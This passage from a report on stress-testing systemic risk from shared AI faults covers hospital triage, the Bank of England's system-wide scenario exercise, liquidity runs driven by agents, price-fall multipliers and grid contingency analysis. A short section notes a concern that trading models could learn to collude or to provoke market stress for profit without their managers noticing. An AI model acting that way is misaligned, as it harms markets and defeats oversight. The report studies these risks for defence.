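| 3 weeks | 302,400 | 6,048 | 720 | Tracing and correcting old decisions |

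If detection takes 15 minutes, the scenario is almost a clean outage. The nurses take over at 06:15, and at each hospital they assess six patients an hour while ten arrive. After T hours the queue is 4T patients long, and a new arrival waits 4T/6 hours. The wait reaches 30 minutes when T is 0.75, so the shortage of nurses causes the hospitals to breach their tolerance at 07:00. The traders have hardly started work, and the grid operators have most of the day to redo their evening forecasts.

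In the nine-hour version, the breach comes sooner. A patient who arrives just after 06:00 and gets the wrong priority is outside the tolerance by about 06:30, eight and a half hours before anybody switches to a fallback. Hiring more nurses for the afternoon would not change that. The hospitals would need to notice the bias within minutes, for example by having a nurse rank a sample of patients without seeing the model's answer.

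After three weeks, most of the affected patients would have gone home, and the hospitals would have to find out which of them were harmed. The participants would include records staff, lawyers and whoever writes to former patients. Banks would have to review three weeks of trades and loans, and they might have used the model's outputs to build other forecasts.

If the organisers fix detection at nine hours, every hospital that uses the model fails however well its staff respond. One remedy is to treat 15:00 as the latest time for the provider's announcement. The oddities at 10:00 are real clues, and the organisers can move the announcement earlier if the bank, the grid operator and the hospital compare notes, or if one of them persuades the provider to investigate. The test then also measures how long detection takes.

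## Running the test on the financial system

In the Monday scenario, treasurers and traders start acting on biased forecasts at 08:00, and the provider does not confirm the fault until 15:00. To estimate the damage, the organisers need to know what each firm would do in those seven hours and how its actions would affect the others. Central banks already have a procedure for this, but they designed it for falls in market prices, not faulty models.

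### How the rounds work

1. The authority sends every firm the same scenario, with a path for prices and interest rates on each day.
2. Each firm calculates its losses and the cash it would have to find.
3. Each firm reports what it would do, such as sell bonds, borrow, or refuse to renew a loan.
4. The authority adds up these actions, allows for firms outside the exercise, and compares the two sides of each planned transaction. If investment funds plan to borrow £10 billion from banks that plan to lend them £2 billion, £8 billion is missing.
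5. The authority works out how the combined actions would move prices and the supply of credit, and writes these second-round effects into a revised scenario.
6. The firms respond to the revised scenario, and the cycle repeats until their answers barely change.

In a top-down test, the authority runs the whole cycle on its own models, but the Bank of England (2024) considers that such models do not easily capture how firms behave under stress. Asking firms how they would respond takes months per round, so organisers may have time for only two rounds.

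### The first system-wide exploratory scenario

The Bank's first SWES followed this procedure with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits world markets for ten working days. Yields on gilts (UK government bonds) rise by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra yield on company bonds rises by 1.3 points. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so holders lose money on both. A mid-sized hedge fund also defaults, which makes firms warier of lending.

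The first round began in November 2023, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. Funds and insurers modelled their losses day by day and explained how they would respond. Banks reported which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy. After publishing its first observations in June 2024, the Bank ran a second round with a steeper fall in company bond prices and tighter borrowing conditions. It also told firms where they had misjudged one another.

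The shock produced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for more collateral on loans and derivatives. Funds and insurers met most of these by pledging assets they already held. But to rebuild their reserves afterwards, the leveraged funds that pension schemes use to match their future payments asked the schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes raised the money by withdrawing from other funds, and company bond funds had to sell about £7 billion of assets as a result. A test of one leveraged fund alone would have stopped when the pension scheme's money arrived, and the fund would have passed.

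There were too few buyers for the company bonds. Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion of them, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Sell orders worth about £3 billion went unfilled. Lower prices in the second round attracted some insurers and pension schemes, but orders worth about £2 billion were still unfilled. Other investors thought they would need weeks or months to start buying.

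Comparing the answers also revealed a mismatch between the funds' borrowing plans and the banks' willingness to lend. More than half of the fund managers counted on raising extra cash through repo, in which a fund sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which none of the participating banks would have lent more. Foulger (2024), in *The SWES*, concluded more generally that individually rational behaviour can combine to create risk, and that exercises covering one sector can miss this.

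The Bank of England found no evidence that falling prices in company bonds would set off significant further sales. Most sellers needed cash or wanted to get rid of particular bonds, so they would have sold at almost any price. The market seized up because buyers were scarce. Organisers of AI scenarios should therefore test whether AI could cause a spiral of falling prices and further sales, rather than build one into the scenario from the start.

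The results depended heavily on the date of the balance sheets. Participants used those from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market. A year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could then cause up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total. A test of firms' AI systems would go out of date at least as fast.

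### From an AI fault to losses, cash shortages and missed payments

A fault can make a bank insolvent, leave it short of cash, or stop its payments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out four areas of concern to the Financial Policy Committee, each leading to a different kind of problem: AI in lending and insurance decisions, AI in financial markets, reliance on AI providers, and cyber attacks.

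Errors in lending threaten solvency slowly. Suppose a bank lends £10 billion, its model predicts that 1% of borrowers will default, and the bank loses 40% of what a defaulter owes. It expects to lose £40 million. If the true default rate is 1.5%, it loses £60 million. Thirty similar banks with the same model would lose £600 million more than they expected, and they would probably discover this at about the same time. The Committee is concerned that they would then lend less, which would hurt the wider economy. It sees a precedent in the 2008 financial crisis, when many lenders mispriced the same risks.

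In markets, the danger is that AI systems take similar positions and then sell together. Firms can also do this without AI. Market intelligence gathered for the Bank of England's November 2026 report suggests that hedge funds helped to push up French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing, and many of these funds follow similar strategies across countries. Organisers therefore need to run the scenario with and without the shared model and compare the results. AI might even reduce the danger, since the Committee notes that better use of data could leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden fall in prices.

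A shared model can also cause a cash shortage before anyone sells a bond. In the Monday scenario, suppose ten banks each expect to pay out £2 billion more than they receive that day, but the true figure is £3 billion. Each plans to borrow any shortfall from the others, but all ten are £1 billion short. The first SWES found a similar mismatch between borrowers' and lenders' plans, but here the lenders would not know until late in the day that they had too little to lend.

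If an AI provider fails, payments can stop even though no bank has lost money. For example, Bank A might be unable to release £500 million because its screening tool is down, so Bank B, which was counting on that money, delays its own payment to Bank C. More capital would not help any of them. The Committee's example is an outage that leaves many firms unable to make time-critical payments. A cyber attack can start any of these chains of events.

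AI agents would shorten the time available to respond. Business Quarter reports that the Committee warned in November 2026 that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, which could cause liquidity pressure even if every agent worked as intended. This would be an interaction failure. For example, a bank might have £50 billion of deposits and £3 billion of immediately available cash. Customers' agents control £5 billion, a tenth of the deposits, and all decide to move it to a safer bank. The bank has three days to find more cash if the money leaves evenly over five working days, but only 36 minutes if it leaves evenly over an hour.

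Those agents belong to customers, so a form that covers only a bank's own AI would miss them. Some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, a reaction organisers could also include in the test. A bank that blocks agents protects its own deposits, but customers may then hurry to move their money out of other banks before those banks block agents too.

### What to add to the templates

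In a SWES, firms fill in templates that cover their holdings, cash needs and planned trades. An AI test needs three more entries for each important decision.

| Addition | What the firm reports | How the organisers use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model identity | Model, version and data source, and the share of trades or payments they influence | To find answers that will change together |
| Speed of action | Time from new information to a completed action, and the most the system can trade or pay before it reaches a limit | To decide how many rounds fit into an hour or a day |
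| Human override | Who can stop the system, how long that takes, and what happens to unfinished orders | To decide when behaviour changes |

Which AI model each firm uses affects how the authority should scale up its results. Suppose participants hold £100 billion of a bond and firms outside the exercise hold another £100 billion. Participants that use Model A hold £40 billion and sell 5% of it, or £2 billion, and nobody else sells. If the authority doubles that figure, it estimates total sales of £4 billion. But if Model A's users outside the exercise hold £70 billion, selling 5% of that adds £3.5 billion. The true total is then £5.5 billion, and an authority that doesn't know which model the firms use has no reason to suspect the error.

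Speed is hard to establish by asking a manager. The first SWES relied on what firms reported they would do, which is reasonable when people make the decisions. But the Committee points out that trading models could learn to collude, or to provoke stress they profit from, without their managers intending or noticing it. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Committee member Jonathan Hall has raised similar concerns about collusion and agents' effect on market liquidity. Firms should therefore feed the scenario's prices and news into a copy of the trading system several times and record its orders each time, since an AI model may respond differently to the same input.

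A copy that trades against a recorded price path cannot move the price, so it shows only the first reaction, and the authority still has to combine the orders and run another round. Testing for collusion requires simulated markets in which many agents trade together, because a copy trading alone has no other systems to collude with. The firm also has to keep the same version of the model for every round, because a new version could give different answers for reasons unrelated to the scenario. In the first SWES, seven months passed between the start of the opening round and the Bank's update on it, which is long enough for a firm to change models.

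The override entry matters because a person may not approve each action. Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on such approval for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reports. One alternative is a kill switch, which stops a trading system altogether. The Bank is exploring the idea, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Organisers should ask each firm what would make it use the switch. If many firms used it at once, they would stop AI systems that were buying as well as those that were selling.

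### A price fall that feeds on itself

A simple example shows how these entries affect the result. Investors hold £200 billion of a bond, and a faulty AI model they share prompts them to sell £4 billion. Each £1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.25%, so the price initially falls by 1%. The investors' systems then react to the fall by selling more.

Let s be the percentage of holdings that they sell for each 1% fall in price. A 1% fall triggers sales of £2 billion × s, which lower the price by another 0.5s%. Each fall is therefore k = 0.5s times as large as the one before. If k is below 1, the total fall is

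1% × (1 + k + k² + …) = 1% / (1 − k)

This has the same form as the multiplier Nagaraj and Lee use for agents that respond to one another. In the table, the initial sale is the first round.

| Sold per 1% fall (s) | k | Fall after 2 rounds | Fall after 5 rounds | Total fall | Total sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% of holdings | 0.25 | 1.25% | 1.33% | 1.33% | £5.3 billion |
| 1.5% of holdings | 0.75 | 1.75% | 3.05% | 4% | £16 billion |
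| 2% of holdings | 1 | 2% | 5% | Does not settle | No limit |

An exercise with two rounds would capture 94% of the total fall when s is 0.5% but only 44% when s is 1.5%. The organisers can partly correct for this by estimating k, which is the second round's new sales divided by the first round's. When s is 1.5%, sales are £4 billion in the first round and £3 billion in the second, so k is 0.75 and the formula gives the full 4% fall. A ratio close to 1 is a warning even if prices have barely moved.

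The formula doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so the organisers need to know how fast the systems act. With s at 1.5%, about 90% of the price fall happens within eight rounds. If people decide once a day, that takes eight trading days, during which the provider could repair the model or buyers could arrive. If agents decide once a minute, it takes eight minutes, a timescale similar to that of the 2010 Flash Crash in US shares.

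The effect of an override also depends on its timing. Suppose staff can halve the systems' response from 2% of holdings to 1%. If they do so right after the initial sale, k is 0.5 and the total fall is 2%. If they wait until the fifth round, the price has already fallen by 5% and falls another 1% before it settles. A kill switch might achieve nothing if it also removed half the buyers. If each £1 billion sold then lowered the price by 0.5%, k would return to 1.

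The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Buyers.** If other investors buy £1 billion of the bond for each 1% fall, net sales in the last row drop from £4 billion to £3 billion per 1% fall, and the price settles 4% down. In the first SWES, many such buyers would have come too late.
- **Limits on what dealers can absorb.** Suppose each £1 billion after the first £4 billion lowers the price by 0.5%. The total fall is then 2% when s is 0.5%, and when s is 1.5% the price no longer settles. The shortage of buyers for company bonds suggests that this is more realistic than a constant effect.
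- **Differences between holders.** All of them react at the same speed and in the same proportion, and nobody has borrowed to buy the bond. Borrowers might have to sell much more once the price fell past a certain point.
- **The size of holdings.** They stay at £200 billion however much investors sell, and the percentage falls simply add up.

"Does not settle" describes the arithmetic and does not predict that the price would reach zero, because holders would first run out of bonds, or an exchange or the central bank would step in. The least certain number is s. The first SWES suggests that s was close to zero for company bonds, where sellers hardly reacted to prices, but AI systems could make it larger or smaller. Firms can estimate s by giving their systems the same scenario with price falls of, say, 1% and 3%.

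### Why capital may not absorb the harm

When a stress test shows possible losses, supervisors usually ask whether banks have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs them. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, question whether capital can also absorb harm caused by AI agents. They adapt the loan formula above, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost times the amount owed. For an agent, expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its reach, which they call the "blast radius".

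Suppose a bank's payments agent malfunctions on one day in 1,000, and each malfunction costs 500 customers £20,000 each. The expected harm is 0.001 × £20,000 × 500 = £10,000 a day, although a day with a malfunction costs £10 million. Halving the number of accounts the agent can reach reduces expected harm as much as halving the probability of a malfunction, and a bank can check an access limit far more easily than a probability of one in 1,000.

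Multiplying the average fault probability by the average reach understates the expected harm if faults are more likely on days when the agent reaches more customers. Suppose nine days in ten are calm, with a fault probability of 0.05% and a reach of 200 customers. On the tenth day markets are turbulent, the probability is 0.55%, and the agent's heavier workload raises its reach to 3,200. The averages over all days are still 0.1% and 500 customers, so the multiplication gives £10,000. But the expected harm is £2,000 on a calm day and £352,000 on a turbulent one, an average of £37,000. To get this figure, the bank would have to average the reach over the days when faults occur, and it may have no such days in its records.

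Nagaraj and Lee's framework also pairs a bottom-up measure of risk with a top-down stress projection and uses consistency between them as a test of sufficiency. A sector-wide exercise can do the same. With 50 banks like the one above, adding up their own estimates gives an expected harm of £500,000 a day. If their faults were independent, two or more banks would have a bad day together about once in 840 days. A top-down scenario in which the shared model fails at every bank gives a harm of £500 million in one day. Both figures can be correct, but a supervisor who saw only the first would prepare for one or two banks in trouble, not 50. Agreement between the two approaches on how bad a day could get is reassuring only if they do not both leave out the same dependency.

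Capital can absorb losses because both are measured in money. An extra £1 million of capital offsets £1 million of losses, and later profits can replace the lost money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this no longer holds when an agent does something irreversible. A bank can compensate a company for a payment that arrived a day late, but it cannot restore the contract the company lost or undo the run that began when other customers heard about the delay.

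They also prove that detecting a fault and reversing its effects cannot substitute for preventing irreversible harm. Prevention here means taking away the agent's ability to perform the dangerous action, or limiting how many firms depend on one model. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. In finance, whether this holds often depends on a design choice. A bank that holds every payment above £1 million for 30 minutes gives its staff a chance to intercept it. The assumption is more convincing for an order that an exchange executes within milliseconds. A stress test can check the assumption for each function by identifying which actions the agent can complete before anyone can stop them.

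Much of the harm in finance is also a loss of money. Capital can absorb the bad loans in the lending example, whatever caused them. It may also reduce second-round effects, because a strong bank can afford to buy when others sell. Some banks entered the first SWES with unusually strong capital positions, and the Bank of England thought they might have been less willing to take on risk at another time of year. The case against relying on capital is strongest for payments, because a bank with ample capital can still miss a deadline.

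Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are only illustrative, so nobody can use their paper to calculate how much capital a bank should hold. Stress tests could supply some of the missing numbers. An inventory shows how many banks a failure would reach, and a scenario gives an estimate of how severe it would be. The probability of the failure remains unknown, but a supervisor does not need it to see that 50 banks would miss the same payment deadline.

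## Testing a power grid against correlated AI errors

A power grid has to match supply with demand every second, whereas a bank that runs short of cash can often borrow until the next day. In the Monday scenario, grid operators in five areas plan for the evening with demand forecasts that are too low. When the AI company confirms the fault at 15:00, the evening peak is about three hours away, so a power station that needs four hours to start can't be ready in time. Grid engineers have a thorough method for checking whether a network would keep working after the sudden loss of a line or a power station. They did not design the method for forecasts or control software that go wrong in many places at once, but they can extend it.

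### How contingency analysis works

Contingency analysis starts from a power-flow model, a set of equations that gives the flow on every line and the voltage at every substation. Its inputs are where power stations feed in electricity and where customers take it out. The power divides among all the available paths rather than following a chosen route. In the simplest version of the model, each path's share is inversely proportional to its reactance, which measures how strongly the path opposes alternating current.

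The operator's software then works through a list of contingencies. For each one, it removes a single component from the full model, recalculates the flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits. If every case stays within the limits, the network passes the N-1 check.

Suppose a city gets its power over three lines. Lines 1 and 2 can each carry 600 MW. Line 3 can carry 350 MW and has twice the reactance of the others, so it takes half as much power as each of them.

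| Case | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City takes 900 MW, all lines working | 360 MW | 360 MW | 180 MW |
| City takes 900 MW, Line 1 lost | – | 600 MW | 300 MW |
| City takes 900 MW, Line 3 lost | 450 MW | 450 MW | – |
| City takes 900 MW, Lines 1 and 2 lost | – | – | 900 MW |
| City takes 1,000 MW, all lines working | 400 MW | 400 MW | 200 MW |
| City takes 1,000 MW, Line 1 lost | – | 667 MW | 333 MW |

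At 900 MW the network just passes, because losing Line 1 pushes Line 2 exactly to its limit. The three lines could carry 1,550 MW between them, but the operator cannot safely let the city draw more than 900 MW through them. If Lines 1 and 2 failed together, Line 3 would have to carry more than two and a half times its limit. Protection equipment would disconnect Line 3, and the city would lose power.

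The last two rows show why the forecast matters to this check. If the operator planned for 900 MW and the city draws 1,000 MW, every line is well within its limit and no alarm sounds, but the network can no longer withstand the loss of Line 1.

Control rooms rerun the analysis with fresh measurements, often every few minutes, so the operator would soon discover the problem caused by the bad forecast. By then, it might be too late for the best response. Starting a power station inside the city, for example, could take hours.

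Planners use the same method to look years ahead. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. Its main planning standard, *TPL-001-5.1*, requires a yearly assessment, which must cover the steady state after a loss, short-circuit currents, and stability, meaning whether the system settles in the seconds after a fault.

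### Which failures are on the list

Nobody can check every combination of failures. A network with 5,000 components has 5,000 possible single failures, about 12.5 million pairs and nearly 21 billion groups of three. At a hundredth of a second per case, checking the single failures takes 50 seconds, the pairs about 35 hours, and the groups of three more than six years.

Planners study selected combinations of failures, many of which have a shared cause. For example, NERC's *TPL-001-4*, an earlier version of the standard, has a separate category for the loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same towers, because one collapsing tower can bring down both. A draft by NERC (2008) defined extreme events as more severe and less probable than these planning events. If a planning event would push the grid past its limits, the planner must draw up a corrective plan. For an extreme event that would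 set off a cascade of failures, the planner only has to evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

The usual case for N-1 assumes that failures are independent. If a line fails on average once a year, the chance that it fails in the half-hour after a particular neighbour does is about one in 17,500. Half an hour is often enough for operators to rearrange the system so that it can withstand another loss. This calculation doesn't apply if both lines depend on the same tower or software.

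NERC's list of extreme events already includes several failures with a shared cause, such as a successful cyber attack, the loss of a gas pipeline that feeds several power stations, and a shutdown of nuclear plants with a similar design problem. But the cases are mostly physical, and each ends with equipment out of service. A forecast is an input to the power-flow model, and planners cannot discover that it is wrong by removing components one by one. They do repeat their studies with higher or lower demand, but mainly to allow for uncertainty about growth over several years.

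The list can grow, though. NERC petitioned its regulator to add single points of failure in protection systems to both the planning events and the extreme events. Protection systems detect faults and disconnect the damaged equipment, so if one of their components fails, a short circuit can last longer and spread further. TRC Companies' *NERC Addresses Single Points of Failure in Protection Systems* describes the new approach as risk-based. In some cases, the cheapest remedy is probably a duplicate component.

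According to Texas RE (2025), the reliability body for Texas, a newer standard requires planners to study extreme heat and cold. Such weather is the closest existing model for a shared forecast error because it can raise demand and disable many power stations on the same day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered this work in June 2023, and the standard began to take effect in April 2026. AI companies release many models in that much time, so planners would need a way to add AI contingencies without waiting for a new standard.

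### Five areas that make the same mistake

Suppose each of the five areas in the Monday scenario normally has a forecast error with a standard deviation of 500 MW. The areas share reserves, which are power stations and batteries that can make up a shortfall at short notice. They set the reserves at three standard deviations of their combined error. From the variance formula for correlated errors, the standard deviation of the combined error is

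500 × √[5 × (1 + 4ρ)] MW

where ρ is the correlation between any two areas' errors.

| Correlation between areas | Standard deviation of combined error | Reserves at three standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,118 MW | 3,354 MW |
| 0.2 | 1,500 MW | 4,500 MW |
| 0.8 | 2,291 MW | 6,874 MW |
| 1 | 2,500 MW | 7,500 MW |

If the areas believe their errors are independent but the correlation is 0.8, they hold less than half the reserves they need, even though each area's own forecast is no less accurate. Their 3,354 MW covers only about 1.5 standard deviations of their combined error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and there is one evening peak a day, the reserves would fall short about 26 times a year instead of once every two years.

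A correlation of zero is too optimistic even without AI, because one cold front can cause forecast errors in several areas at once. An operator that measures the combined error over past years already accounts for this, but it may hold too little reserve if the correlation rises. For example, if weather alone produces a correlation of 0.2 and all five areas then adopt the same AI model, the correlation might rise to 0.8. The operator's records would still support reserves of 4,500 MW until they included enough bad days.

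Buying another 2,374 MW of reserves is an expensive answer. Suppose instead that each area keeps its old forecasting method, which has a standard deviation of 600 MW and errors that are independent between areas, and averages it with the AI forecast. The old method's combined error has a standard deviation of 1,342 MW. If its errors are also unrelated to the AI's, the average has a standard deviation of

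½ × √(2,291² + 1,342²) ≈ 1,328 MW

and the areas need about 3,983 MW of reserves. The less accurate forecast is valuable because its errors are different. This is a favourable case, since both methods probably use some of the same weather data. A large gap between the two forecasts would also give staff an early reason to suspect a fault, and averaging alone would hide that gap, so the operator should display both.

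A faulty update can do more damage than these standard deviations suggest. If it makes the forecast for each of the five areas 1,000 MW too low, the total shortfall is 5,000 MW. With independent, normally distributed errors, all five would be that far too low only about once in 160 million forecasts, but a single shared fault could cause it at any time.

### Shared weather data and the use of AI on the grid

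Real forecasts already share many of their sources. Wind, solar and demand forecasts all depend on the weather, and many forecasters start from the output of a few public centres, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many AI weather models also share training data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet were all trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. A flaw in ERA5 could affect all three, though sharing training data does not prove that they make the same errors on the same day.

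There is much less public evidence about vendors, because utilities have little reason to announce whose forecasts they buy. New York's compulsory inventory of AI at utilities may help if the regulator asks for model names. Until then, a correlation of 0.8 between areas is an assumption, which organisers can start to test by comparing the areas' past forecast errors hour by hour.

The best public description of a grid operator's own AI is ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, had two machine-learning tools that forecast how much charge batteries would hold and how much power large flexible users would take, from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT updated the forecasts hourly. Staff used them to help analyse the market, and the tools did not control power stations.

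Each ERCOT tool averages the results of seven machine-learning models and uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces errors that only one model makes, but if all seven learn from the same operating records, an error in those records can still affect the average. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

ERCOT was more cautious about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. It listed possible uses, such as recommending emergency actions to operators, including cutting off some customers, but considered the models not reliable enough for critical applications without expert oversight. It also noted that NERC's security standards restrict its use of cloud computing. This makes a grid control room and a bank less likely to fail because of the same cloud-hosted model, although the control room could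 still depend on that model indirectly through a forecast bought from a vendor.

Grid operators might use AI in contingency analysis itself. ERCOT limits the range of its real-time studies because calculating how to run the grid securely at the lowest cost takes so long. Machine learning might speed up these calculations, which could help considerably by letting operators check more combinations. But a fast model trained on ordinary days might wrongly classify a rare combination as harmless, and operators would then never run the full calculation that could have revealed the danger. If several operators bought the same screening tool, they could all miss the same dangers.

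ERCOT's August 2025 paper gives evidence of how long errors can last. Most of the pricing anomalies ERCOT analysed came from faulty data fed into the program that tells power stations how much to produce. Some problems could go undetected for more than six months under its existing rule-based checks, and it was developing an AI tool to find them faster. AI models have improved a lot since the paper was published, so operators may now use them more widely.

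### When control software acts in unison

A forecast error usually builds up over hours, but control software can change the balance of the grid within seconds. Suppose one company's AI system controls 60 batteries of 50 MW each, all supplying power at full output, and a false price signal makes it switch them all to charging. Each battery goes from supplying 50 MW to drawing 50 MW, a change of 100 MW, so the grid is suddenly 6,000 MW short. An N-1 list that contains each battery separately would test a change of only 100 MW at a time.

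No battery in this example is broken or exceeds its limits. Many sites following the same rule can cause a large loss, and grid operators have seen this with simpler equipment than AI.

### The data-centre losses in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and six faults occurred in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as designed.

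Each fault briefly cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of its normal level. Data centres have batteries to cover these dips, but many also had equipment that counts them. Typically, after three dips within a minute, this equipment switches the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres.

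A sudden loss of demand leaves too much power on the grid, so frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level that evening, although operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC concluded that operators had not anticipated the loss. They had traditionally planned for power stations disconnecting, but not for so many customers disconnecting at once.

This was an interaction failure. The line's equipment correctly attempted to restore service, and each data centre had good reason to protect its computers from unstable power. The faults came in three pairs. If more than a minute had separated one pair from the next, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and the counters would typically not have triggered. Once engineers know about such a combination, they can change the timing of the attempts to restore service, and NERC advised grid companies to consider the effect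 on large customers when setting that timing.

Another loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when part of a transmission line overheated and pulled free, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. The protection system again worked as designed. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes an initial loss of 2,970 MW. The resulting high voltage prompted more data centres to move to backup power, which removed another 1,099 MW. This second-round effect began about a minute after the initial loss.

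PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Demand across its area fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, a net loss of nearly 3.8%. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted range in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes NERC allows. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM belongs to a network that covers most of eastern North America, and the size of that network limited the rise in frequency to 0.092 Hz above the normal 60 Hz. The same loss would have a greater effect on a small, isolated grid.

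In these events, protection and backup-power equipment at different sites responded in the same way, and there is no evidence that AI errors played any part. They are relevant to AI by analogy, because they show that a common setting can turn a routine fault into a loss larger than any single power station would cause, even when no site malfunctions. Each data centre could have passed its own backup-power test, because the test would have checked whether the computers stayed on.

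The analogy is weaker in two respects. The data centres were close together and responded to the same voltage dips, while a faulty AI update could affect unconnected grids on different continents. The counting rule was also simple enough for the owners to explain when NERC asked. An AI system may have no rule that anyone can read, so engineers would have to test its behaviour with many inputs.

Evidence from Texas suggests that differences among large electronic loads limit how many disconnect at once. ERCOT (2024) found that some sites were much more sensitive than others to similar voltage dips, so an engineer cannot predict a group's response by testing one site. Even with this variety, ERCOT saw a high potential for a single fault to remove more than 1,000 MW of load in far west Texas.

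Wind and solar farms had a similar problem earlier. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that many of them disconnected during minor disturbances because of settings in the equipment connecting them to the grid. PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019. Data centres have now had a similar problem, which suggests that operators should ask about shared settings whenever a new kind of equipment spreads quickly.

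### The rules that followed

NERC had acted before the largest event, issuing a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, to grid companies and planners on 4 May 2026. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes that it was the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. NERC had found that the companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

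The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions. Three of them would also suit shared AI:

- Planners should collect the settings of each site's protection and backup equipment and include them in their models.
- They should identify credible events in which many computational loads would leave together, add them to their contingency files, and tell the operators who balance supply and demand how large the loss could be.
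- They should treat a change in a site's settings or purpose as a reason to repeat their studies.

The AI equivalent of the last action would be a new study after a major model update. The companies had to report their progress to NERC by 3 August, but they face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions.

On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to submit binding standards for computational loads by the end of 2026 (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). NERC plans two phases, with more standards to follow in 2027 (FERC, 2026). The drafts it opened for comment until 18 September covered grid connection and data for models, communication with operators, and coordination of protection equipment (NERC, 2026). Wharton reports that the first phase will not set a minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance.

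Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would set ride-through requirements sooner than the second phase of NERC's. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), PJM's rules would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply, so part of the risk could remain until January 2028. PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

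PJM's head of system operations called the situation "unsustainable" after the third large-load disconnection event in two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). The region already has around 10 GW of these loads and may add up to 30 GW by 2030.

A size threshold can miss small facilities that fail together. A hundred 40 MW data centres with the same settings could remove 4,000 MW of demand from the grid, even though each falls below a 50 MW threshold. Similarly, a regulator that asks only large power stations about their control software could miss an AI model that runs thousands of small batteries. A better threshold would use the total power that responds to one setting or one model.

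### Would protection and operators contain an AI error?

The grid's existing safeguards would probably contain a shared forecasting error in most cases. Protection relays respond to measured currents and voltages, so a false forecast cannot stop them from reacting to a short circuit. Power stations automatically adjust their output when frequency changes. If frequency falls too far, other relays disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Human operators can overrule a forecast, start reserves and call a power station. In July 2026, automatic equipment and operators together managed the sudden disconnection of almost 4,000 MW.

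Operators have the best chance of responding in time when errors develop slowly. In the Monday scenario, demand in one area exceeds its forecast at 10:00. If the operator there treats this as a possible model fault and alerts the other four, they can start the four-hour power stations before lunch. They can also replace the AI forecast with the previous week's demand, adjusted for temperature, which would be crude but would not share the errors caused by the update.

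Fast errors give operators less time to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that sudden drops in large loads and strong oscillations happen in seconds, leaving little or no time for a real-time response. In the July event, the operators managed the aftermath but could not have prevented the first wave. The 60 batteries in the earlier example would finish switching before anybody could read an alarm. Only limits set in advance, such as a cap on how quickly each battery may change its output, would slow them down.

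Physical protection can also contribute to the problem. Its first task is to prevent damage to equipment, and disconnecting is often the safest way to do that. In Virginia, the data centres' own protective equipment removed the demand. Disconnections like these can raise the voltage and trigger further disconnections on a much larger scale. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after high voltage disconnected power stations, which raised the voltage further.

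Protection also does not guarantee that everyone keeps their electricity. If the relays cut off a tenth of customers and the rest of the network survives, the relays have worked as intended, but the operators have breached the tolerance in the Monday scenario, which requires them to meet demand without cutting anyone off. Test organisers should therefore record how many customers lost power and for how long, as well as whether the grid stayed intact.

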